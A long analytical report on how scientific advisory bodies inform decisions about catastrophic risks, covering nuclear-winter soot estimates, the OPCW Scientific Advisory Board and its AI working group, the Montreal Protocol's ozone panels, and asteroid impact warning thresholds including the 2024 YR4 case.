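soot in the stratosphere = area burned × fuel per square kilometre × share of the fuel that burns × soot per tonne of fuel burned × share of the soot that rises high enough

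The soot estimate is the product of five quantities, so their errors multiply. Suppose that the true value of each quantity could be half or double its best estimate. If all five errors were in the same direction, the soot estimate would be too high or too low by a factor of 32. Independent errors would usually cancel in part, and a typical error would then be a factor of about five in either direction. But the errors may well be related. For example, a city with little to burn would also produce weaker fires, which lift less of their soot into the stratosphere.

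The last quantity is the most disputed. Scientists have good evidence that intense fires can push smoke to the edge of the stratosphere, and sunlight can then heat the soot and lift it further. But rain may wash out much of the soot on the way up, which the committee calls a major unknown. Many earlier studies assumed a height for the smoke instead of calculating it from the fire. Historical city fires are a limited guide because building materials, city layouts and fire safety have changed.

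Scientists at universities and civilian agencies tend to find that severe cooling is likely, while those at American weapons laboratories, such as Livermore and Los Alamos, tend to find that it is unlikely. Ross thinks the laboratories have a stake in the answer, because severe cooling would undermine the idea of a first strike. He also criticizes them for working apart from the civilian scientists, who learn about the laboratories' research from conferences and journals.

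Ross's account explains why outsiders might distrust the laboratories, but it can't be used to estimate how much soot would rise. A laboratory physicist could have a bad motive and still be right about rain. Ross also admits that many of the civilian scientists have views on nuclear strategy too, and that not all criticism of their findings is dubious.

The National Academies were in an awkward position because the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which runs the weapons laboratories, paid for their study. The committee did not take the laboratories' side. It mostly avoided saying which studies were more credible, and concluded that the uncertainties prevent anyone from predicting the precise results of a given war. It mainly recommended a series of comparisons in which several teams run their models with the same inputs. For instance, one group of models would establish a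 high and a low estimate for soot, and the next group would test how each affects the climate. Climate scientists already make such comparisons for global warming. For nuclear war, the comparisons would show whether two teams disagree because they model fires or clouds differently or because they assume different wars.

This seems the right approach, but the civilian teams and the UN panel should help to set the models' inputs. The committee also wants the NNSA to bring together experts to write more realistic scenarios and to coordinate better maps of what cities contain. Those inputs largely determine how much soot a model produces, so if the NNSA controlled them, many people would suspect it of choosing the result.

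### Realistic cases and worst cases

According to Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects*, the National Academies called for less attention to extreme cases and more to the range of possible outcomes when they presented their report. This is partly a sensible correction, because many older studies assumed a war with tens of thousands of powerful warheads, more than the world now has.

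The committee's scenarios are realistic, but they don't include the worst case. The committee assumed that countries would use half of their stockpiles because they would want to keep some weapons for defense against others. This assumption is reasonable for a typical case, but it is little help in assessing a war in which leaders lose control or expect to lose their weapons if they don't fire them. Even the largest scenario uses only 2,000 warheads, fewer than the 2,100 to 2,200 that Rahman says are on high alert today.

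The arsenals may also grow. The last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons expired in February 2026, and Rahman said he expected the world total to rise for the first time since the Cold War. A panel interested in extreme outcomes would need at least one scenario larger than the committee's largest, clearly labeled as a worst case so that readers did not mistake it for a forecast.

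### What scenarios can show without a probability

A scenario study estimates what would follow if a particular war happened, which is enough for some decisions. A leader considering a nuclear strike needs to know whether the smoke would ruin their own country, but not the probability of war, because the decision itself largely determines it. Sagan's argument depends entirely on this kind of conditional finding, which is probably why the soot dispute has been so bitter.

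Conditional findings can also help countries outside the war. A government that learns its rice harvest would probably fail after a distant nuclear war can review its food stocks and import routes. It can compare some policies even without knowing how likely the war is, because halving the death toll would reduce expected deaths as much as halving the chance of war.

The method fails when governments have to compare nuclear war with other hazards. If a war would kill five billion people and has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening each year, the expected toll is five million deaths a year. If the chance is one in a hundred thousand, it is 50,000. Preventing nuclear war could therefore deserve far more money than preparing for pandemics or far less, and research on soot can't determine which because it doesn't estimate the probability of war.

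Estimates of the chance of war are weak. A UN survey from September 2026, covered in Veja's *Terceira Guerra Mundial se torna maior risco global, aponta relatório da ONU*, questioned some 1,300 people from government, business, universities and other organizations about global risks. About 36 per cent thought a large-scale war could affect a significant part of humanity within a year, and 76 per cent thought one could within seven years. These percentages are shares of respondents, not probabilities of war, and a large-scale war need not be nuclear. The Lancet Commission on threats to health went further in October 2026 by measuring 17 threats in years of healthy life lost. It judged a nuclear catastrophe unlikely but warned that one could threaten humanity's survival, according to *Nuclear conflict, malicious AI use could threaten humanity’s survival by 2100* (2026).

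A study that leaves out the probability of war still involves judgments about likelihood. The National Academies committee ranked some wars above others when it called its scenarios plausible and half the stockpile a more likely figure than all of it. The UN panel will have to do the same when it chooses its scenarios. Its mandate would still allow it to explain why it chose each one, how much the results change with the amount of soot, and which results hold even under the laboratories' assumptions. Governments should know whether severe food shortages appear only under the highest soot estimates. If they appeared under nearly all of them, the dispute over soot would matter much less than it seems to now.

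## The OPCW Scientific Advisory Board

The Chemical Weapons Convention requires its 193 member countries to maintain a permanent board of scientists and review new science every five years. These requirements guard against the neglect that followed the UN's 1988 study of nuclear war. *Statement by Mr Günter Povoden, Chairperson of the OPCW Scientific Advisory Board* (2024) notes that no other disarmament treaty has a scientific advisory body written into its text.

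### How the board got into the treaty

France first suggested a scientific council in 1987, according to The Trench's *Constructive ambiguity, or the insertion of science review in the CWC*, a history of the negotiations. French diplomats argued that new science could make the future treaty harder to enforce. Two years later they added that scientists could assess such changes objectively, because science crosses cultures and national interests. Because the proposal was vague, nobody had much reason to object.

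The treaty's negotiators deliberately left some of this vagueness in place because they disagreed about how to divide responsibility for the board between the member states and the OPCW's Director-General, who runs the organization's staff. They chose wording that each side could read in its own way, which diplomats call constructive ambiguity.

A preparatory commission worked from January 1993 to April 1997 without agreeing on terms of reference for the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board. When the Chemical Weapons Convention came into force on 29 April 1997, it obliged the Director-General to set up the board. Member states then settled the terms in about seven months, and the board first met in September 1998.

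A deadline and a new Director-General helped. It may also have helped that Iran, Pakistan and Russia, all important in the earlier talks, ratified too late to attend the first conference of members. The wider conditions were unusually good too, since the Cold War had ended and the widespread use of chemical weapons in the Iran-Iraq war had made a ban urgent. Still, the order of events probably mattered, because governments argued about the details only after they had committed themselves to having a board. Negotiators on biological weapons have no such commitment to force them to a conclusion.

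### How advice reaches governments

The Director-General appoints the board's 25 members after consulting member states. They come from universities, industry and government, and serve fixed terms as individuals. They can still have ties to their governments. For example, Povoden, who chaired the board until the end of 2024, is an Austrian colonel.

The board meets at least once a year, and Povoden says that it has agreed all its reports by consensus. When a subject needs closer study, the Director-General can create a temporary working group with a fixed mandate and a list of questions. Past groups have studied biotoxins (poisons that living things produce), methods of investigation and the growing overlap between chemistry and biology. Their advice goes through several stages:

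1. The working group writes a final report for the board.
2. The board considers the report and decides whether to adopt it. It also makes recommendations of its own after each annual session.
3. The Director-General decides which recommendations to accept and sends a written response to the Executive Council, a group of 41 member states that oversees the OPCW's daily work.
4. The Council can discuss the advice, as can the annual conference of all members. Neither has to act on it.

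The board also writes a longer report for the review conference that members hold every five years. Members must take new science into account at that conference, which is a fairly light duty. Clapham and Hotchkiss (2025), in *Preventing spread of chemical weapons in an era of rapid technological change*, count 45 recommendations in the 2023 report, more than in any earlier one. Both work for the OPCW, and Hotchkiss is the board's secretary. They call the advice crucial, but leave how the OPCW has used it for a later article.

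The board's findings do not automatically trigger any action. Even an alleged chemical attack may not be enough for the OPCW's staff to act on their own initiative. In the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026), Fernando Arias, then Director-General, told the Council that his staff had no authority to do so over allegations from Sudan's civil war.

The board avoids the IPCC's line-by-line negotiations, but it depends heavily on the Director-General, who appoints its members, creates its working groups and responds to its advice. The Director-General has good reason to want accurate science, but also to prefer questions the organization can act on.

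Funding also limits the board. When OPCW member states set its terms of reference in 1997, they agreed to pay for travel to one meeting a year and allowed extra meetings only at no cost to the OPCW. Many of the board's activities still depend on voluntary contributions, so it is more likely to study subjects that interest donors.

### The nerve agents added in 2019

In March 2018, attackers used a nerve agent to poison a former Russian spy and his daughter in Salisbury, England. The agent belonged to a family not on the treaty's schedules, the lists of chemicals subject to special declarations and inspections. Member states added new nerve agents to the schedules in 2019.

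Using these agents as weapons was already illegal before the 2019 decision, because the treaty counts any toxic chemical, whatever its origin, as a chemical weapon if someone uses its toxicity to kill or harm people. Arias explained this principle in March 2026, after five European governments concluded that someone had poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a toxin first found in frogs. The 2019 decision changed only what governments must declare and what inspectors can check.

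OPCW-approved laboratories analysed samples from Salisbury. The board's job was to advise on the science, and only member states could change the schedules.

The board's later requests show how much scientific work remained after the decision. In 2023 it recommended a workshop where experts could share information about the new entries. It repeated the request in OPCW's *Report of the Scientific Advisory Board at Its Thirty-Eighth Session* (2024) and *Report of the Scientific Advisory Board at Its Thirty-Ninth Session* (2025). By then, the board noted, scientists had published more about the chemicals, and it wanted someone to compile the results and identify what was still missing.

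Governments had therefore acted while the published science was still fairly thin. That seems reasonable, since they could hardly wait for a full literature on a secret weapon that someone had already used. But any panel that reviews only published research might have had little to offer when governments needed to decide.

The board would like to be involved earlier next time. In 2025 it also proposed a workshop on chemical warfare agents and the substances used to make them, to inform continuing talks about further changes to the schedules with scientific evidence.

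### The 2021 decision on chemicals that act on the brain

The treaty lets police use some toxic chemicals, such as tear gas, but forbids armies to use them as a method of warfare. Chemicals that act on the central nervous system, including some sedatives and anaesthetics, are a harder case because a government might want to spray them into a building to subdue the people inside. In 2021 member states adopted an understanding that spreading such chemicals as an aerosol is not legitimate law enforcement under the treaty.

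This decision combined a scientific question with a political one. Scientists can estimate how close a sedating dose is to a lethal one and how unevenly an aerosol would spread through a room. Member states had to decide whether a government may take that risk with people's lives, and what the treaty's exception for law enforcement meant.

The board still wanted more work on the science afterwards, and in 2023 it proposed a working group on these chemicals. In 2024 it asked the OPCW to keep the idea under consideration. Arias told the board at its 2024 session that the risk of the chemicals being misused had grown. Yet the next working group he created was on AI, and by 2025 the board was suggesting a workshop on the chemicals instead of a working group.

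In both cases, it is easier to establish who made the decision than how much the board's advice influenced them. Governments also had their own intelligence, weapons experts and disputes with one another to consider, and no rule made either decision depend on a scientific finding. The board's follow-up requests are clearer evidence of its limits. In 2025, it was still repeating at least two of its 45 recommendations from 2023.

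### The working group on AI

The board's proposal for a working group on AI moved much faster. The board had followed AI for years, with a section in its 2018 review report and a 2022 workshop on AI in chemistry. It recommended the group in May 2024. Arias agreed and announced his decision to the Executive Council that July (OPCW, 2024). The group's one-year mandate began on 1 January 2025.

Arias probably needed little persuading. He had held his own meeting of AI experts in April 2024, a month before the board's recommendation. In June he told a conference in Berlin that AI posed a "high risk", according to Stickings (2024) in *Morocco to host talks on 'worrying' prospect of AI chemical weapons*. The contrast with the group on brain-acting chemicals suggests that the board's advice has most effect when the Director-General already agrees with it.

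The group had 15 members from 14 countries. It met in The Hague in April and September and in Shanghai in June, with video meetings every two weeks for most of the year. It heard 26 presentations, half of them from invited experts. Four subgroups divided the technical work, but the whole group had to reach consensus on the findings. The United States and the European Union helped pay for the work and China hosted the Shanghai meeting, so rival powers were evidently willing to support a technical study of a sensitive subject.

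The group published its OPCW report, *Artificial Intelligence*, in March 2026. It found that AI is already changing the parts of chemistry that matter most to the treaty. Software for designing molecules and planning how to make them reduces the time and expertise chemists need, and it could do the same for someone with harmful intentions. Automated laboratories, some of which customers can use remotely, could also change the signs that inspectors look for.

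The working group thinks AI can lower some of the technical barriers to making chemical weapons, but it points out that practical experience, materials and equipment have historically been major obstacles. Stickings mentions an experiment in which an AI system suggested 40,000 potentially toxic substances in six hours. Making a weapon takes much more than a list of candidates, and the evidence does not imply that anyone with a computer can now do it.

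The group made 16 recommendations in five areas:

| Area | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | 2 | Keep track of advances in AI and automated laboratories |
| Outreach | 4 | Draw up a list of warning signs that someone is misusing AI |
| Verification | 3 | Use AI, with human review, to process the declarations that governments submit |
| Staff and training | 5 | Hire data scientists and software engineers |
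| Help for member states | 2 | Pair countries that have advanced AI skills with countries that are still developing them |

Half of the recommendations concern the OPCW's own inspections, staff and training, and only the last one in the table lists member states among those who should act. The Director-General can therefore start on much of the advice without asking governments to change the treaty. But the advice also avoids most of the questions on which governments might disagree, such as whether to restrict certain AI tools. The working group accepts that the OPCW has no mandate to govern the misuse of AI, but thinks the organization could help develop certification standards.

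In their presentation of the results, *Temporary Working Group on Artificial Intelligence*, Hotchkiss and Mousannif (2026) call the analysis "policy-neutral" and leave political considerations to the Director-General and member states. The term fits the findings better than the recommendations, because deciding which companies the OPCW should approach, or whether it should spend money on AI specialists or on inspectors, involves priorities as well as chemistry.

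Spending may be the main obstacle. The board asked for access to experts in AI and synthetic biology in 2024 and for more staff with expertise in new technologies in 2025. The working group's request for AI specialists was therefore the third such request in three years. Governments also want to spend the same budget on other things. At the Council's March session, the UK supported restoring 241 industry inspections and giving more regular funding to work in Syria (UK government, *Statement to the 111th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW*, 2026).

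At that session, Arias called the report relevant and up to date and said he hoped member states would use it as a basis for discussion. It was already on the OPCW's website, which let governments read the advice sooner, but the board had not yet adopted it and Arias had not yet endorsed it.

The board's next session was due in May 2026. Arias has since left office, so his successor, Sabrina Dallafior, will largely decide what to do with the recommendations. She also has to deal with what remains of Syria's chemical weapons programme. Hindustan Times' *Watchdog chief says urgent to find remaining Assad-era chemical weapons* reports that she described this as urgent on a visit to Damascus. In March the OPCW still had 19 unresolved questions about Syria's declarations and more than 100 possible sites to examine. This work could easily delay the hiring of software engineers.

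### The cost of avoiding speculation

The working group chose to study matters of direct relevance to the OPCW and its members instead of "speculative or long-term technological possibilities". Its instructions likewise covered current technology and expected near-term progress, and listed nine questions on subjects such as new capabilities, warning signs and tools the OPCW could use. None of the questions was about how many people the worst misuse of AI might kill or how likely such misuse was.

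There are good reasons for this choice. Fifteen people had a year to produce advice for an organization with limited powers, and a report on distant dangers would have given its staff less to act on immediately. Consensus would also have been harder to reach on subjects with little evidence. Even the AiXist Consortium (2025), an alliance of non-governmental organizations that works on AI and existential risks, listed the group among the initiatives that had increased international attention to AI and chemical weapons.

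It is too early to know whether the narrow focus has given the board more influence. Specific recommendations are easier to adopt than vague warnings, but the board has made specific requests before and had to repeat them.

For chemical weapons alone, the group probably lost little by leaving out global catastrophes. US intelligence put the death toll of the 2013 attack on Eastern Ghouta, a suburb of Damascus, at more than 1,000. Killing 10 per cent of humanity would take around 800,000 attacks on that scale. Larger attacks are possible, but a chemical cannot reproduce and spread from person to person as a virus can.

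AI is different because it affects several hazards at once. Clapham and Hotchkiss describe how companies and researchers are building it into robotics, drones and biotechnology as well as chemistry. If the same advances also helped someone create a dangerous pathogen, the worst outcome would fall outside the OPCW's main responsibility, and its scientists could describe the chemical part accurately but miss most of the danger.

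The phrase "speculative or long-term" also combines two properties that a panel on extreme outcomes would have to separate. A danger is speculative if there is little evidence for it, and long-term if it lies far in the future. Neither property describes how severe the danger is. A very deadly chemical attack might need no new technology, so a body could examine that danger without speculating about the future of AI.

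Scenario exercises, which the OPCW already uses, are a suitable way to study how new technologies could cause harm. In November 2023, 48 people from 24 countries met at its technology centre to work through an imaginary chemical attack, from the preparations to the investigation. When the board discussed the exercise the following year, Povoden suggested a similar one in which experts would deliberately look for harmful uses of new technologies. The official responsible for the OPCW's work on terrorism saw value in the idea but had no immediate plans to try it. The AI group has since recommended exercises on automated laboratories, though these would explore real uses and not necessarily the worst ones.

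A short horizon is also awkward when advice moves slowly. The board was due to consider the AI group's results two years after requesting the group, and the results go to the Director-General and the Council only after that. The group concluded that AI is changing too fast for any single assessment to remain sufficient. If its experts look only a year or two ahead, some of what they predict will already have happened by the time governments respond.

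## Ozone panels and asteroid warning: findings tied to agreed action

Governments and their space agencies agreed on part of the response to ozone loss and asteroids before the scientists reported, whereas governments need not act on a report from the OPCW's board. The Montreal Protocol requires governments to review their controls on ozone-depleting chemicals at least every four years. The asteroid bodies have agreed how large, how likely and how soon an impact must be before they issue a warning or start planning a space mission.

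### The three ozone panels

The ozone layer, part of the stratosphere, absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light, which causes skin cancer and damages crops. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in fridges and spray cans, release chlorine that destroys ozone. Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol in September 1987 to control CFCs and similar chemicals, and every country has since joined.

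Three panels of experts advise the member countries, which the treaty calls parties. Delegates used reports from all three when they drafted decisions in 2024, according to IISD (2024), a think tank that covers environmental talks:

- The Scientific Assessment Panel reports on the state of the ozone layer and on the chemicals in the atmosphere.
- The Environmental Effects Assessment Panel reports on what extra ultraviolet light does to health, crops and ecosystems.
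- The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel reports on substitutes for the chemicals, including how well they work and what they cost.

If the first panel finds that ozone is thinning faster than expected, the third, the technology panel, can advise on whether factories could stop making ozone-depleting chemicals sooner. UNSCEAR does nothing comparable for radiation. Like the OPCW's AI group, the technology panel calls its advice policy-neutral, according to a UNEP meeting record. Some of its experts come from the industries that the treaty regulates, so they know what substitutes cost but may also have an interest in what the panel advises.

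The panels report every four years, and the parties schedule time to consider the results. For the current round, they asked for the reports by 31 December 2026 so they could discuss them in 2027. The scientific panel's timetable, from the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), allowed about seven months between the first comments on early drafts and a final text in June 2026. Authors and reviewers then met in Geneva in July to settle the executive summary, which governments do not approve line by line.

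According to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), the assessment's executive summary is finished and the full report is due at the end of the year. Besides its usual subjects, the assessment covers a proposal to cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere, including the effects on ozone. The previous assessment, in 2022, projected that the ozone layer would return to its 1980 state by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere (WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* (2025)).

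### Tightening controls without a new treaty

The Protocol has a special procedure, called adjustment, for changing the limits on chemicals it already controls. It works as follows:

1. A party proposes a new limit or an earlier deadline, and the treaty's secretariat sends the proposal to every party at least six months before the meeting that will decide on it.
2. The parties consider it on the basis of the panels' assessments and try to reach consensus. If they can't, a two-thirds majority can adopt it, as long as this includes a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the developed ones.
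3. The decision binds every party, including those that voted against it. It normally takes effect six months after formal notice, and no parliament has to ratify it.

A tighter limit can therefore become binding little more than a year after somebody proposes it. Adding a new chemical takes much longer, because it requires an amendment that countries must ratify. Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced CFCs in many fridges and air conditioners, do not destroy ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. The IPCC and the technology panel examined them in a joint report in 2005. Micronesia and Mauritius proposed controlling them in 2009, but governments adopted the Kigali Amendment only in 2016, and it came into force in 2019 (The Indian Express, *The Kigali Amendment at 10*, 2026).

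The parties have apparently never used the two-thirds rule. According to UNEP, delegates heard in July 2026 that a contest for one committee seat might force the first vote in the Protocol's 40-year history. The rule may still have helped, since a government that knows it could lose a vote has a reason to compromise, whereas a member of the Biological Weapons Convention can refuse.

The best-known adjustment followed an alarming scientific finding. The original treaty required developed countries only to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the 1990s, and in 1990 the parties changed this to a full phase-out by 2000. The scientific panel's 1991 assessment then reported the first significant evidence that ozone was also declining over the middle latitudes of both hemispheres in spring and summer, when people spend time in the sun and crops grow. In Copenhagen in November 1992, the parties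 moved the deadline for developed countries from 2000 to the start of 1996. They cited the panels' assessments as the basis for the change in the text they adopted.

The assessment wasn't the only cause. In February 1992, NASA scientists announced that they had measured record levels of ozone-destroying chlorine over the far north. Days later, President George H. W. Bush said the United States would stop making CFCs by the end of 1995. The United States, one of the largest producers, had thus chosen the date nine months before the parties did, and chemical companies were already developing substitutes. But the finding gave the other governments a shared reason to adopt the same deadline, and the adjustment procedure let them do it quickly. Neither of the OPCW decisions on nerve agents and brain-acting chemicals is as clearly linked to a scientific report.

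### The world avoided

Several research teams have modelled a world without the Protocol. *What would have happened to the ozone layer if chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) had not been regulated?* (Newman and colleagues, 2009) assumed that production of ozone-depleting chemicals would have grown by 3 per cent a year. In the simulation, the world lost 17 per cent of its ozone by 2020 and 67 per cent by 2065, compared with 1980. By 2060 the ultraviolet light that burns skin had more than doubled in northern summers outside the tropics.

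This simulation probably exaggerates what the treaty achieved. It assumes that all countries would have left the chemicals unrestricted for decades, however bad the damage became. But the United States had already banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, nine years before the treaty.

An older study is more useful for judging the adjustments. *Estimates of ozone depletion and skin cancer incidence to examine the Vienna Convention achievements* (Slaper and colleagues, 1996) compared three futures for the United States and north-western Europe. Skin cancer rates would quadruple by 2100 without any restrictions and double under the original 1987 treaty. Under the rules governments agreed in Copenhagen, including the earlier deadline for CFCs, the increase would peak at almost 10 per cent around 2060. Much of the benefit therefore came from tightening the treaty after countries had signed it.

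The 1987 agreement was modest, and governments could easily improve it. They signed it before scientists had established what caused the Antarctic ozone hole, and long before either of these simulations existed. A body that waits for a confident account of the worst case may miss the chance to set up a procedure like this one.

It's unclear whether the world avoided by the Montreal Protocol would have been a global catastrophe. Skin cancer alone would not have killed 10 per cent of humanity. A two-thirds loss of ozone might also have ruined harvests, but Newman and colleagues did not model farming. The closest work on plants, *The Montreal Protocol protects the terrestrial carbon sink* (Young and colleagues, 2021), estimated that by the end of the century, damaged vegetation and the soil beneath it would have held 325 to 690 billion tonnes less carbon, adding 0.5 to 1.0°C of warming.

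This is almost certainly the source of UN Secretary-General António Guterres's claim, quoted in Braun (2023), *Ozone layer recovers, limiting global warming by 0.5 Celsius*, that the Protocol avoided up to 1°C of warming by protecting plants. Two similar figures measure other things. According to IISD, the original controls may avert up to 1°C by 2050. The treaty's secretariat uses "up to one degree" for the warming that the Kigali Amendment and more efficient cooling could avoid by 2100. The amendment alone would avoid 0.3 to 0.5°C. Adding these figures together without checking how much they overlap would risk double counting.

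Measurements of the real ozone layer show a smaller effect because they compare today with the worst year, not with a world that never acted. The 2026 ozone hole was the largest in a decade, at 10.5 million square miles. Paul Newman, who led the 2009 study, estimated that it would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if the chemicals were at their 2000 peak (The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026)). The previous year's hole was the fifth smallest since 1992. Unusual winds explain much of the difference, so the size of the hole in a single year is weak evidence of whether the treaty is working.

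### Findings that led to weaker decisions

The four-year cycle guarantees that governments will discuss a finding, but they can still decide to do very little. A current example is feedstocks, chemicals that factories use as raw materials for other products. The Protocol does not limit them, because its drafters assumed that only about 0.5 per cent of production would escape into the air. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* that this assumption has not held.

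The parties already had a warning from the 2022 assessment, which found that feedstock emissions were larger than expected, according to the International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026). Yet they postponed a decision on feedstocks in November 2025, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025). Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports that feedstocks and spacecraft debris could together delay the ozone layer's recovery by up to a decade.

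Another example is HFC-23, one of the most potent greenhouse gases the treaty controls. Governments report how much of it their factories emit, but scientists measuring the air find a higher total. The scientific and technology panels updated the parties on this gap in Kigali in November 2026. According to the Ozone Secretariat, the parties responded by encouraging countries to share data voluntarily and asking the scientific panel for more analysis. They failed to agree on new monitoring stations, although the network has few in the global South.

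This is a fairly weak response to evidence that some reports must be wrong. But the panels could at least detect the problem without relying on governments to admit it, whereas the OPCW has to send inspectors into a factory to learn as much.

Decisions about money seem to follow the panels more reliably. Every three years the parties refill a fund that helps developing countries comply, after the technology panel estimates how much is needed. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026) describes delegates examining the latest estimate. In November the parties agreed on $695 million for 2027 to 2029, with $360 million in new money and the rest left over from earlier years. They had to agree on a figure, so the estimate was hard to ignore.

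### Two asteroid bodies and three thresholds

Asteroid warning is not based on a treaty. The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN) was formed after a UN recommendation but operates independently of the UN. Its observatories and research institutions look for dangerous asteroids and comets, calculate their orbits and collect everyone's observations in one place. In the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group (SMPAG), space agencies work out how they might deflect one. SMPAG had 18 member delegations and 7 observers in October 2023, according to Koschny (2023), and IAWN has a permanent seat.

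Members of the two bodies worked out the thresholds together, and SMPAG accepted them in February 2017. SMPAG's *Recommended Criteria & Thresholds for Action for Potential NEO Impact Threat* sets out three:

| Action | Size of object | Chance of impact | Time until impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAWN issues a warning | Over 10 metres | Over 1 per cent | Any |
| Preparations on the ground begin | Over 20 metres | Over 10 per cent | Within 20 years |
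| SMPAG starts planning missions | Over 50 metres | Over 1 per cent | Within 50 years |

Each number has a practical reason. Most objects larger than 10 metres could send a blast or fragments to the ground. The 1 per cent figure is a compromise between alarming people needlessly and warning them too late, and SMPAG thought the public and governments could understand it. At 10 per cent, astronomers can narrow down the strip of land where the asteroid might fall, so local authorities know who needs to prepare. SMPAG set the size for that step at 20 metres because an object of about 18 metres did surprising damage over Chelyabinsk, Russia, in 2013. The 50-year limit would leave time to send a spacecraft to examine the asteroid before anyone tried to deflect it.

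Astronomers often have to apply these thresholds before they know an asteroid's size. They can measure how bright it is, but a small, shiny object can look the same as a large, dark one. The usual formula is:

diameter in kilometres = (1,329 ÷ √albedo) × 10^(−H/5)

When an asteroid's size is unknown, SMPAG uses an absolute magnitude (H) of 26 for its 50-metre threshold. Absolute magnitude measures brightness, with higher numbers for fainter objects. An asteroid with H = 26 is about 48 metres across if it reflects 3 per cent of sunlight, but only about 22 metres if it reflects 15 per cent. The threshold therefore sensibly errs on the side of caution, since space agencies would sometimes start planning for an asteroid that turned out to be smaller than 50 metres.

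The commitments are also limited. IAWN "shall" warn, but SMPAG only "should" start planning, and the text does not name anyone to lead preparations on the ground. No threshold obliges an agency to launch a spacecraft. The bodies probably found it easier to agree because they promised only information and plans.

The thresholds have a more serious flaw for global catastrophes, because they require the same probability for every object above a minimum size. An asteroid with a 0.9 per cent chance of hitting Earth and killing 800 million people, or 10 per cent of humanity, would not meet the threshold for a warning, even though the expected death toll would be 7.2 million. An asteroid with a 1.1 per cent chance of killing a million people in one city would meet it, with an expected toll of 11,000. Astronomers would certainly speak up about the first asteroid anyway, and the Torino scale, which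 they use to describe impact risks to the public, combines probability with energy. But a trigger meant for extreme outcomes should require a lower probability as the possible harm grows.

### Asteroid 2024 YR4

The first real test involved an asteroid about 60 metres across, large enough to devastate a city but far too small to threaten civilization:

- **December 2024.** Astronomers discovered 2024 YR4. They had few observations at first, so the range of places it might be in 2032 was wide and included Earth.
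- **Early 2025.** The chance of an impact on 22 December 2032 passed 1 per cent, and IAWN issued its first ever threat warning, according to ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 will not impact the Moon* (2026). The chance peaked at 3.1 per cent, or 1 in 32, before further observations ruled out an impact in February (Scientific American's *Notorious asteroid 2024 YR4 won't crash into the moon after all* (2026)).
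- **Spring 2025.** The James Webb Space Telescope observed the asteroid in March, which helped astronomers measure its size. By then it was no danger to Earth, but the refined orbit left a 4.3 per cent chance that it would hit the Moon.
- **February 2026.** Most astronomers had expected to lose sight of the asteroid until 2028. A team found two short periods when Webb might detect it against stars whose positions were known very precisely, and the telescope succeeded on 18 and 26 February.
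- **March 2026.** NASA announced on 5 March that the asteroid would not hit the Moon (EarthSky). It should pass at a distance of about 21,200 kilometres.

The asteroid met the thresholds for a warning and for mission planning because it was larger than 50 metres and the possible impact was less than eight years away. The probability of an Earth impact never reached the 10 per cent needed for preparations on the ground. A lunar impact was more likely than an Earth impact ever was, but the thresholds apply only to Earth.

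The warning system worked, but the case shows much less about how agencies would respond, because the danger disappeared within weeks, before any of them had to decide whether to pay for a spacecraft. Earlier scares lasted longer. SMPAG's list includes the asteroid Apophis, which astronomers discovered in 2004. They did not rule out an impact in 2029 until 2006, or one in 2036 until 2013.

### Why the probability rose before it fell

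Asteroid 2024 YR4 looked increasingly dangerous as its estimated probability of hitting Earth rose, though it was never going to hit. Better observations narrow the range of places where an asteroid might be, so Earth takes up a larger share of that range as long as it remains within it.

A simplified example shows how this works. Earth is about 13,000 kilometres wide. Imagine that the asteroid will cross Earth's path somewhere along a line, and that every point on the line is equally likely:

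- With a few observations, the line is 1.3 million kilometres long and includes Earth. The chance of impact is 13,000 ÷ 1,300,000, or 1 per cent.
- More observations shorten the line to 420,000 kilometres. Earth is still on it, so the chance is 13,000 ÷ 420,000, or 3.1 per cent.
- Another set shortens the line to 150,000 kilometres, and Earth is no longer on it. The chance falls to zero.

If the asteroid had been heading for Earth, the first two steps would have looked the same, and the chance of impact would then have kept rising towards 100 per cent. So the increase was a good reason to pay more attention, but it did not mean the probability would keep rising.

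By the same reasoning, most warnings of a 1 per cent chance of impact should turn out to be false alarms, even when astronomers make no mistakes. If the probabilities are accurate, today's figure equals the average of the figures astronomers might have tomorrow. An asteroid with a 1 per cent chance of impact can therefore have at most a one-in-three chance of ever reaching 3 per cent. Out of 300 asteroids that reach 1 per cent, about 100 at most would go on to reach 3 per cent, 3 would hit Earth, and the other 297 warnings would be false alarms.

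People may accept this many false alarms about asteroids because new observations usually settle whether an asteroid will hit, and the early steps impose little burden. They would accept fewer if every warning closed airports.

### What made these links possible

Four conditions seem to have helped in both cases. Scientists could measure the danger, a small number of organizations could act on it, the first steps were affordable, and nobody was deliberately trying to cause harm. The last condition fits ozone less well than asteroids, because some companies resisted controls and others have traded banned chemicals illegally.

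Two successes are weak evidence for a general rule, especially since people discuss these cases because they succeeded. Nitrous oxide is a useful comparison because the same panels assess it for the same governments. It destroys ozone, but the Protocol does not control it. Much of it comes from fertilized fields, so controls would affect farmers worldwide, who have no cheap substitute for fertilizer. In July 2026 Lesotho proposed asking the panels for more information and immediately withdrew the proposal, but delegates still debated it heatedly, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin. Some argued that the gas was outside the treaty's scope, although the parties had already added HFCs, which don't deplete ozone. The number of producers and the cost of substitutes probably explain the difference better than the treaty's purpose.

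Feedstocks show that the conditions aren't sufficient. Scientists can measure the emissions, and they come from a limited number of factories, but governments still put off a decision.

The table is a rough judgment of how other hazards compare:

| Hazard | Scientists can measure the danger in advance | A few organizations can act | First steps are affordable | Nobody intends harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
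| Ozone loss from CFCs | Yes | Yes | Yes, with substitutes | Mostly |
| Asteroids | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
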